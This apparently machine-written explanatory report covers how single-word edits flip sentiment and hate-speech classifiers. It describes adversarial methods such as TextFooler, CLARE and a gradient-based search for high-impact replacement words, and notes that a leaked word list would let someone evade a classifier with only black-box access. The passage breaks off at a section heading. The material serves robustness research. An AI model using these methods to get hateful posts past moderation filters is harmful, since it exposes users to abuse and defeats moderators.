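# How single-word changes affect sentiment and hate-speech classifiers, and what this means for content moderation

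## How classifiers are used to moderate posts and reviews

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns text to a category. Social networks, news sites and forums use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, such as those against hate speech, and shops and travel sites use them to tell favourable customer reviews from unfavourable ones. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they are fast enough to check every post on a site where staff could read only a fraction. They also make mistakes. For example, swapping one word for another can change the category a classifier assigns, even when a human reader would say the text still means the same thing. How much this matters depends on what the classifier outputs and how the platform uses it.

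### From comment to decision

Suppose that a reader of a local paper writes under an article, "Only an idiot would vote for this stadium." The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt one falls apart into several fragments. (Some models skip this step. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, described a model that works from characters instead, and tested it on emoji, mixed languages and disguised spellings. It was the next version of Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.) The model then converts every token into a list of numbers, and layer after layer of arithmetic adjusts each list according to the other tokens in the sentence, so that "idiot" ends up with different numbers in an insult and in the title of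 Dostoevsky's novel. A last step boils all of this down to one number, z, which can be positive or negative and of any size, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 1.0 for the stadium comment, the score is 0.73. The platform acts on comments that score above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would remove this comment or hold it for a moderator. If z were 0.8, the score would be 0.69 and the platform would publish the comment. An edit can therefore get a hostile comment published without making it look friendly. Near the threshold, lowering z by 0.2 is enough, but a comment with a z of 5 (a score of 0.993) would need a much larger change.

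Some thresholds are chosen more carefully than others. Coral, a comment system for news sites, set its toxicity threshold at 0.8 by default and let each newsroom change it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found ad hoc thresholds, such as 0.7, which the papers often did not report. A more careful method is to test the classifier on labelled examples and choose the threshold that meets a target for either false positives or false negatives. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, set its thresholds this way.

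Perspective's scores put comments in a useful order, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of texts that was half toxic, and that real comment sections have a much smaller share of toxic comments. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of roughly two million news-site comments, of which about 2.5% were toxic. If a score of 0.8 were exactly right for the half-toxic collection, it would mean odds of four to one that a comment was toxic. Among the news comments, the same score would mean odds of four to thirty-nine, or a probability of about 9%.

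### What the categories mean

Sentiment is the attitude a text expresses towards its subject. Classifiers usually label it positive or negative, and sometimes neutral. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows the United Nations in defining hate speech as offensive discourse against individuals or groups based on inherent characteristics such as race, religion or gender.

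The stadium comment is arguably toxic, but it is not hate speech. A calm statement that the members of some religion are unfit to teach children is hate speech, even if it contains no rude words. A furious review of a kettle has negative sentiment, but it is not hateful and not necessarily toxic. The difference between toxicity and hate speech is easy to overlook in practice, because toxicity scores are readily available and people use them to draw conclusions about hate speech.

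Much of the research treats each of these categories as a yes-or-no label, which leaves out degrees of severity, disagreement among raters, and differences between platforms' rules. Measuring Hate Speech, a widely used dataset, gives posts a continuous severity score, which researchers have to split into two classes before they can test an ordinary classifier on it. Raters disagree because they understand the comment or their instructions differently, and Kivlichan and colleagues note that no amount of extra training data removes that kind of uncertainty. *Case as Judge* (2026) observes that the same post may break one platform's rules but not another's, or break them only after a policy update. Some systems do use finer labels. The scheme in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has nine for unsafe material, with separate labels for intolerance, rudeness and threats. But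 platforms still have to decide whether to keep or remove each post, which is probably why yes-or-no labels persist.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an offending text that it misses. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) connects false positives with over-moderation (taking action against content the rules allow) and false negatives with under-moderation (leaving up content the rules forbid).

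The counts below are invented, apart from the share of toxic comments, which is the 2.5% of the news-site data.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 200 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 250 |
| Not toxic | 300 (false positives) | 9,450 (true negatives) | 9,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 200 out of 500, or 40%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, here 200 out of 250, or 80%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Accuracy is nearly useless here because the imaginary classifier is right about 96.5% of the comments, while a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 97.5%.

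Precision also depends on how common the offending texts are. If the same classifier, with the same two error rates, checked 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments, its precision would rise from 40% to 96%. Test collections often contain a far larger share of hateful text than a live site does, so test results can overstate the precision a platform will get. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 91.1% and a recall of 80.6% for Llama Guard 3, an open safety model from Meta, on a benchmark of 7,838 machine-written texts. On a platform where hateful text is rarer, fewer than nine in ten of its flags may be correct.

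Moderators quickly notice low precision. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a trial in which a toxicity model reported comments to the moderators of a Reddit forum, who asked the researchers to switch it off because so many of the reports were wrong. Company figures can hide the problem. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta presents this as data on "enforcement precision", but the denominator includes the vast majority of posts that nobody would think of removing, so the figure doesn't show what share of the removals were mistakes.

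### What a platform does with the score

In the simplest arrangement, the software hides or deletes any post that scores above the threshold, and no person looks at it. Every error then takes effect immediately and stands until somebody appeals or complains.

Alternatively, the score only assists a human moderator, who sees it next to the comment or gets the highest-scoring comments first. Moderators can then correct many false positives. If they read all 500 flagged comments in the table and judged each one correctly, they would fix 300 of the 350 errors. The other 50, toxic comments that the classifier passed, would stay up because moderators would never see them. An edit that lowers a post's score can therefore keep moderators from seeing the post, as well as change the classifier's decision.

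Highest-first is not the best use of the moderators' time, either. Kivlichan and colleagues compared it with sending people the comments about which the model was least certain, ranked by p(1 − p), where p is the score; the product is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards both ends. The uncertainty ranking did better across a variety of models and amounts of reviewing time. (They assumed that human reviewers are always right, which flatters any system with people in it.)

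A cascade uses score thresholds so that software decides the clear cases and people review the borderline ones. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two cut-offs, one for removing harmful posts automatically and another for skipping review of posts that are clearly harmless. Only posts that score between them reach a person. In *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of review queues at Facebook, the type of content and its number of views also helped determine whether a reviewer would see it. Newer designs give reviewers the model's reasons along with the hard cases, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends. The effect of changing a word depends on which cut-off the score crosses. A post that drops below the automatic-removal cut-off goes to a moderator, and it escapes review only if it also drops below the lower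 cut-off.

Reviews are handled differently from posts, since a sentiment score rarely decides whether a review is published. A hotel chain might use the scores to send angry reviews to customer service, to choose which reviews its site shows first, or to put "87% positive" at the top of a page. One misclassified review changes a percentage based on 400 reviews by 0.25 points, but it can leave a complaint unanswered when the scores determine what customer service sees.

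### Who can see inside the model

White-box access means being able to inspect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and to compute its gradients, which show how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. Black-box access means being able only to submit texts and see the output. Customers of commercial moderation services have black-box access, but they usually get the numerical score and can submit many texts. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, sent about five million queries to five services for their audit. Someone posting on a social network gets much less information, often only whether a post stayed up or disappeared.

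The distinction matters when reading the research because a method that needs gradients works on a downloaded model but cannot be used directly on a service that returns only scores. It also separates ordinary users from insiders, who are employees, contractors and suppliers with more access to a classifier than the public has.

### What is in use in late 2026

Commercial moderation services take a text over the internet and return scores for categories such as insult or threat. The five in the audit were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. The provider picks the categories and may change the model without notice, while the customer picks the score threshold.

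Organisations that want their own classifier often start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a descendant such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, and fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled posts. *xList-Hate* (2026) calls models of this type the standard backbone for supervised hate-speech classification. They are small by current standards but can perform almost as well as larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters (learned weights) and a Llama model with 8 billion on the same data. The DeBERTa model averaged 77.5% over four benchmarks on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the Llama model averaged 78.4%. Speed and cost matter a lot when a classifier has to check every comment. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) argues on these grounds for a BERT-type system in which simple rules handle the easy posts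 before the model runs.

In the newest approach, a large language model receives the written policy together with the post and judges whether the post violates it. Liu and colleagues, who used data from Meta's own products, had the model write out its reasoning before answering and used the probability of the "violation" answer as the score. A platform can then change its rules by editing the policy text, and *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model specialised for this. Thresholds are less useful here because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives it, so most scores fall close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues got a more graded score by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging. *Case as Judge* reports that repeated runs on the same borderline post can also disagree. This makes it harder to tell whether a changed word or chance produced a new verdict.

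Large platforms are moving toward moderation by large language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, though people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools being tested were built on large language models. The change seems to be well under way. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have taken over about half of human review requests. In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. But some Meta staff say the systems miss nuance and wrongly remove posts, particularly in languages other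 than English, according to Guardian reporting cited by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

Much of the research relies on Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 and is now shutting down. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack, and it covers 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers, so the same text could get a different score a year later. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. Some users are turning to language models instead. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software,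 the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* recommends using a language model for triage, with instructions that each community can write for itself. Researchers will find Perspective harder to replace, because nobody will be able to rerun old experiments on it, including those that tested how changing a word affects its scores.

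## When a changed verdict counts as an error

A flip, meaning any change in a classifier's verdict after an edit, is only sometimes a mistake. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a BERT-based film-review classifier that correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive after "film" was changed to "films". The new verdict is wrong because the sentence still advises readers to skip the film. If "Skip" had been changed to "See" instead, positive would have been correct.

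### The definition

A flip is an error if the classifier labelled the original text correctly, the edit replaced, added or removed one word, and human readers would still give the edited text its old label. In symbols, let f(x) be the classifier's label for a text x, let O(x) be the label that readers would give it, and let x′ be the same text with one word changed. The error then requires

f(x) = O(x), O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

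Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use the same conditions but allow any number of replaced words. They call these errors fickle. They call the opposite error, in which the edit changes the correct label but not the verdict, obstinate. In one of their examples, a model that detects duplicate questions correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a near-copy. After "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of the two questions, the model still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

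For a text that the classifier got right to begin with, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Verdict stays | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| Readers keep the label | correct | fickle error |
| Readers change the label | obstinate error | correct |

Reducing one kind of error can easily increase the other. A classifier that gave every text the same label would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a BERT model to ignore synonym swaps while judging whether one sentence followed from another. The success rate of synonym swaps at flipping the verdict fell from 36% to 11%, but the rate at which antonym swaps wrongly left the verdict unchanged rose from 56% to 63%.

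Misspellings and odd spacing are a separate problem. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, includes five tests of this sort, among them missing letters and missing spaces. Readers would keep the label here too, so a classifier that misses the disguised post has made an error. But readers can still recognise the original word, while the model receives unfamiliar fragments. A single-word change replaces one ordinary word with another. As a defence, a spelling checker can therefore repair many disguised words but would not flag "films".

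### Hard cases

Adding "not" usually reverses a claim, so the verdict should usually change too. "I hate immigrants" is hateful and "I do not hate immigrants" isn't, so a classifier that flags both has wrongly kept its verdict. But "not" reverses only the part of the sentence it applies to. "It was dull and it was not long" is as negative about the film as "It was dull and it was long". Some cases fall in between, such as "The food is not poor", which withdraws a criticism without offering much praise, and a classifier with only the labels positive and negative has no good label for them.

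Flip counts can include correct changes of verdict. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured each word's flip capability (κ), the share of correctly classified sentences that the word can flip by replacing one of their words. κ includes flips where the replacement also changes the sentence's meaning. For film reviews, the ten words with the highest κ were mostly negative ones such as "never", so some of their flips are presumably correct.

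Swapping one identity term for another in a neutral sentence should not change a classifier's verdict, so if the verdict changes, that is a clear error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT sentiment model on sentences like "I am a black woman". The model always labelled them negative when the term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". In a hostile sentence, however, the same kind of swap can change the correct label.

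Whether a single-word edit should change a classifier's verdict depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or a nationality, or at people for belonging to one. They therefore label "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful. Replacing "capitalists" with a religious group makes the sentence hateful under this definition, so a hate-speech classifier should change its verdict. A toxicity classifier should flag both versions, and a sentiment classifier should label both negative.

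Adding a friendly word to an insult shouldn't change a classifier's verdict, though the score might reasonably dip a little. "Only an idiot would vote for this stadium, friend" is still an insult, and arguably a worse one than the same sentence without "friend."

Quotation is harder to judge because a reply that quotes a hateful statement in full and adds "Statements like that are deeply hurtful" contains all the words of the original abuse. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on replies that experts had written to hateful posts. GPT-4, the most accurate model they tried, flagged 8.89% of the replies as hate speech, and a RoBERTa hate-speech model flagged 17.78%. These are errors but not flips, because nobody edited the replies. If a one-word edit then changes a wrongly flagged reply's verdict to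 not hateful, the flip corrects an error. But changing "hurtful" to "accurate" turns the condemnation into an endorsement, so a flip to hateful would be correct.

Some texts have no agreed label. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests because the people they interviewed disagreed about when a joke is hateful. For such texts, we can't tell whether a changed verdict is an error until somebody sets the labelling rules.

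### Tests built on the distinction

Ribeiro and colleagues turned these ideas into a testing method called CheckList, which needs only black-box access and has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, often generated by putting different verbs and nouns into a template such as "I didn't love the food". An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes an edit whose effect is known in advance. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

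Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they work on unlabelled texts, but they don't establish whether the first output was right. They also need a tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. Suppose adding "friend" lowers the stadium comment's score from 0.73 to 0.69 on a platform with a threshold of 0.7. The platform would then publish the comment, which is an error by the definition above, but the test would not count it because the score moved by only 0.04. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same kinds of test to language models that receive their task in a prompt.

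Contrast sets instead test for obstinate errors, in which a model keeps its verdict even though the correct label has changed. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to test examples that typically reverse the correct label. A model scores a point for contrast consistency only if it labels every text in a set correctly. The experts did not look at any model's output, so that their edits would not be tailored to one model. Across ten datasets, performance fell by up to 25% from the original tests. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, since adversarial edits are meant to preserve the correct label. They also point out that a good result proves little, because no set covers all the possible edits near a text.

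Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers inserted a word like "supposed", changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Others changed the star rating. An older type of neural network, trained on the original reviews, scored 79.3% on the originals and 55.7% on the rewritten ones, not far above guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less.

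Two workers given the same review often changed different words. Their edits overlapped by 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. One new word can easily reverse what a reader takes from a seven-word sentence, but it will seldom do so in a long review, which usually expresses its opinion in several places.

### Checking the meaning automatically

Researchers can't ask human readers to judge millions of edited sentences, so they use substitutes for human judgment. One is a list, set in advance, of acceptable replacements for each word. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) assumes such a list and counts any wrong verdict as an error if the edited sentence uses only listed replacements. This method is only as good as the list. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", where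 replacing "race" with its synonym "competition" makes nonsense of the phrase.

A more common check uses sentence embeddings. An encoder model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and the researchers compute the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v of the old and new sentences:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The closer the similarity score is to 1, the more alike the sentences are supposed to be. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the score was above 0.8.

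Words with opposite meanings can pass this check. Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts because both describe films, meals and weather. Their vectors can end up close together, while a legitimate but rarer synonym lies further away. Chen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between distance and the correct label. Some methods use word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, which helps with individual words. But a sentence's vector also reflects the unchanged words, which make up nearly all of the sentence in a one-word edit.

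Perplexity measures something else, namely how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token. (BERT, which Xu and colleagues used, predicts each token from the words on both sides.) Low perplexity suggests fluent writing. It cannot show that the meaning survived, because "The food was bad" is just as fluent as "The food was good".

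Large language models may be unreliable judges of whether a changed verdict is an error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified examples of attacks on chatbots. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overstated how often the attacks worked. The paper did not test one-word edits, so its results may not carry over fully.

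### What human readers say

Even when people judge the changes, the wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed requiring an average of at least 4. They argue against asking whether two sentences are similar, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even when they mean opposite things.

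Two well-known methods of generating adversarial examples failed to preserve meaning well enough, with average scores of 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. Both replace words with supposed synonyms, often several per text. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's verdict became negative, and this was counted as a successful attack. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

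Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until raters agreed that the meaning survived. This required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentence vectors, plus a grammar check. The attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Cut-offs this strict probably reject some harmless changes too. Still, 0.98 is much stricter than the 0.8 that Xu and colleagues required, even allowing for differences in how the two studies computed similarity.

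*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports that, for every attack method it compared, some of the successful attacks had changed the text's sentiment. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool classifiers without changing a text's meaning. In manual scoring, only 11% of the entry's altered texts kept their meaning.

However, an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label. "Gargantuan character interaction" is not what the reviewer meant by "Great character interaction", but a reader might still take it as praise. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 participants judged texts from nine word-replacement methods. They gave the expected sentiment label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The edits therefore account for about 17 points of the altered texts' shortfall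 from 100%, and ordinary disagreement accounts for the rest. The number of replaced words made no difference to how often people gave the expected label, so a small edit can't be assumed to preserve it.

Xu and colleagues ran the human check most relevant to single-word changes. For each of two datasets, they took 100 examples on which their one-word method and two other methods, TextFooler and CLARE, had all succeeded. Two crowd workers judged whether each altered text belonged to the original category.

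| Method | Film reviews: label kept | News topics: label kept |
|---|---|---|
| One-word method | 93% | 87% |
| CLARE | 83% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 80% |

These are good results for the one-word method, and they suggest that most of its successes on such texts are real errors. The exact figures are less reliable, because the workers saw a proposed label and could agree, disagree or say they weren't sure, which may encourage agreement, and there were no unaltered texts for comparison. The two workers gave the same answer for 79.0% of the film reviews and 83.3% of the news items. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who let people choose the label themselves, got the opposite ranking for the two rival methods, with 85.9% for TextFooler and 55.4% for CLARE. The choice of examples and the form of the question evidently make a large difference to the results.

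Xu and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on a hate-speech dataset, but they report no human ratings for it. The film-review figure can't be used instead, because a negative review usually has several negative words, while a short hateful post may depend on a single slur. If an attack replaces that slur with a neutral word, the post may no longer be hateful, in which case the classifier is right not to flag it.

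## Measuring how often one word changes the verdict

Most methods for fooling a text classifier can change as many words as they need. Xu and colleagues examined three of these methods on a BERT classifier and found that many of the successful edits changed only one word.

| Method | News topics: success rate | News topics: one-word share of successes | Film reviews: success rate | Film reviews: one-word share of successes |
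|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how CLARE searches for edits. At every position in a text, CLARE considers replacing the word, inserting a new word after it, or merging it with its neighbour. A language model proposes words that fit the gap. CLARE discards any that would change the sentence's embedding too much, and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then makes whichever edit in the whole text reduces that confidence most, and makes another only if the verdict has not changed. On film reviews, the first edit was enough in 66% of CLARE's successes. CLARE succeeded on 90% of the reviews, so a single edit flipped about 60%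 of all the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

One-word flips are also common in classifiers that detect misinformation. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, collected 6,503 successful edits across five tasks and three types of classifier. By their figures, about 36% of these edits replaced a single word, the most common number of replacements. But many of the flips may not have been errors, because human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the altered texts kept their original meaning. The sample included edits of any size, and nearly all of it came from attacks on the classifier that was hardest to fool, so the other texts may have kept their meaning more often.

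Xu and colleagues also noticed that the same words changed the classifier's verdict in different sentences. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly caused it to label business news as technology news. This suggested measuring how often each word could change the verdict across a whole collection of sentences, as well as whether each sentence's verdict could be changed by a single word. In a February 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, Xu had already proposed an attack that replaces one word with another of high "adversarial capacity". Xu and colleagues posted a fuller study as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal *Expert Systems* published it in July 2025.

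### Flip capability and robustness

The study's two measures, κ for words and ρ for classifiers, use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly before the edit. Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can hide many changes. *perturber* (2026), which tested how small edits to questions affect language models' answers, found that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model. Accuracy barely changed on any model because the swaps corrected nearly as many answers as they spoiled.

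To test a word on a sentence, researchers substitute it for each of the sentence's words in turn and run the classifier on every version. If any version gets a wrong verdict, the word can flip the sentence. For example, testing "optimist" on the comment "Only an idiot would vote for this stadium" produces eight versions, seven of which still contain the insult. The other is "Only an optimist would vote for this stadium", which a toxicity classifier should let through. "Optimist" still counts as able to flip the comment because κ includes flips that change the meaning.

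Let A(i, j) be 1 if word j can flip sentence i and 0 if it cannot. With n sentences and v words, the flip capability of word j is the share of sentences it can flip:

κ(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(i, j)

Single-word robustness, ρ, is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence:

ρ = (1/(n·v)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − A(i, j))

There are n·v pairs, so the 1s inside the brackets add up to n·v and contribute exactly 1 to ρ. That leaves

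ρ = 1 − (1/(n·v)) Σⱼ Σᵢ A(i, j)

For each word j, the inner sum divided by n is κ(j). Therefore

ρ = 1 − (1/v) Σⱼ κ(j)

ρ is 1 minus the average κ, so 1 − ρ is the chance that a randomly chosen word can flip the verdict on a randomly chosen sentence if every position is tried.

A toy case with four sentences and five words shows how this works:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D | Word E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
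| Sentence 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average κ is (0.75 + 0.25)/5 = 0.2, so ρ is 0.8. Every sentence in the table can be flipped despite this fairly high robustness score. Someone who knew about words A and B would have an attack success rate of 100%, provided the edits also met the similarity rule.

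The same ρ can also occur with a much lower attack success rate. Suppose words A, B, C and D could each flip sentence 1, and no word could flip any other sentence. There would still be four flips among twenty pairs, so ρ would be 0.8, but the attack success rate could not exceed 25%.

The gap can be enormous with a realistic vocabulary. If each sentence had exactly one word out of 20,000 that could flip its verdict, ρ would be 99.995%, but an attacker who found those words could still flip every verdict. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, reports both the share of all edited images that changed the model's answer and the share of original images for which at least one edit did.

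Xu and colleagues argue that ρ measures robustness to one-word changes better than the attack success rate does, because the success rate records only whether each sentence can be flipped. ρ does give more detail, since it can distinguish a classifier with one weak spot per sentence from one with thousands, even if both have a success rate of 100%. But someone trying to get a post past a filter needs only one word that works, so the success rate is more relevant to deliberate evasion. ρ doesn't quite measure accidental flips either, because people who change a word by chance don't try it in every position. A word that flips a 32-word review in only one position counts in full towards κ, though placing it at random would succeed only about 3% of the time.

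### Estimating κ without trying every word

The film reviews in the study average 32 words, and Xu and colleagues tested a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, which excluded punctuation and word fragments. Trying every word in every position therefore produces around 640,000 versions of an average review. They did this for BERT on two datasets to get exact values. The film reviews took 115 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), or about seven minutes per review. The news items, which are longer, took 197 GPU hours.

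A gradient can replace most of the work of testing word swaps one by one. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that the model starts from) estimates the effect of swapping the words. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that this estimate needs only one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient, whereas exact results would require running the model on every possible swap. *HotFlip* (2017) used this shortcut to attack text classifiers, at first by changing single characters.

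Xu and colleagues begin by replacing the word at position k with a blank. They run the classifier on the result to get p, the probability it gives to the correct label, and g, the gradient of log p with respect to the blank's embedding. The estimated log probability of the correct label after putting word w in that position is

u(w, k) = log p + g · (e(w) − e(blank))

where e(w) and e(blank) are the embeddings of the word and the blank. The lower u is, the more likely the word is to flip the verdict. For a 32-word review, 32 runs of the classifier give estimates for all 640,000 versions, since p and g are the same for every word tried in a given position.

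The formula assumes that the classifier's response is a straight line, which works well for tiny changes but is less reliable for a change as large as replacing a whole word. So Xu and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which versions to check first. They run the classifier on the most promising ones and stop after a set number of failures in a row, normally 512. They then try words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label, each in its most promising position, and stop by the same rule.

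Every flip they count is real, because the classifier actually gave the wrong verdict, but they miss any flips among the versions they don't check. The estimates therefore give a lower bound on κ and an upper bound on ρ.

For BERT on film reviews, the estimate of ρ was 86.4% and the exact value was 83.8%. The average κ was therefore estimated at 13.6% but was actually 16.2%, so the shortcut found about five in six of the flips. The estimate was closer on news topics, at 91.5% compared with an exact value of 90.9%. With the shortcut, each film review needed about 12,000 runs of the classifier instead of 640,000. Xu and colleagues also tried taking the gradient at the original word instead of at a blank, but this found fewer flips in the same amount of time.

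The shortcut requires white-box access because it uses gradients. But anyone who has the list of high-impact words can use it with only black-box access, which is why Xu and colleagues mention that an insider could leak one.

### How much a single word can do

In the exact measurements on film reviews, 95% of words could each flip at least 12.4% of the correctly classified sentences. The most effective 0.1% of words, about twenty, could flip as much as 49.4%. On news topics, the figures were 6.5% and 38.7%. Xu and colleagues' wording suggests that the higher figures are maximums, but they may be minimums for the top group, because elsewhere the paper reports that one word could flip 49% on news topics.

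Almost any word can flip one film review in eight, probably in part because the new word has to replace an old one. In the stadium comment, "optimist" flips the verdict because it removes "idiot", and "farmer", "child" or "Tuesday" would remove it just as well. If a classifier's verdict on a sentence depends on one word, nearly any replacement for that word can flip it, so the sentence counts towards the κ of nearly every word in the vocabulary. κ therefore combines the effect of adding the new word with the effect of removing the old one.

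The paper's figures for the top words give the share of sentences that each word can flip, not its share of all flips. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an MIT News article (Chandler, 2025), mistakenly reported that a tenth of one per cent of the vocabulary could "account for almost half of all these reversals" in some applications. The average κ on film reviews was 16.2%, so if each word in the top 0.1% had a κ of 49.4%, those words together would account for 0.001 × 49.4/16.2, or about 0.3%, of all the sentence-word pairs that flip. Even if each of them could flip every sentence, they would account for only about 0.6%. The other flips come from thousands of ordinary words, each of which can flip a smaller share of the sentences.

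Chandler is still right that a short list of words can reveal most of a classifier's weak spots, so testers don't need to try the whole vocabulary. The article also quotes Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the study's senior author, as saying that "most of the time" the successful edits changed just one word. In the comparison of the three earlier methods, that was true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but on news topics one-word changes never made up more than 39% of successful edits.

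### How often the one-word attack succeeds

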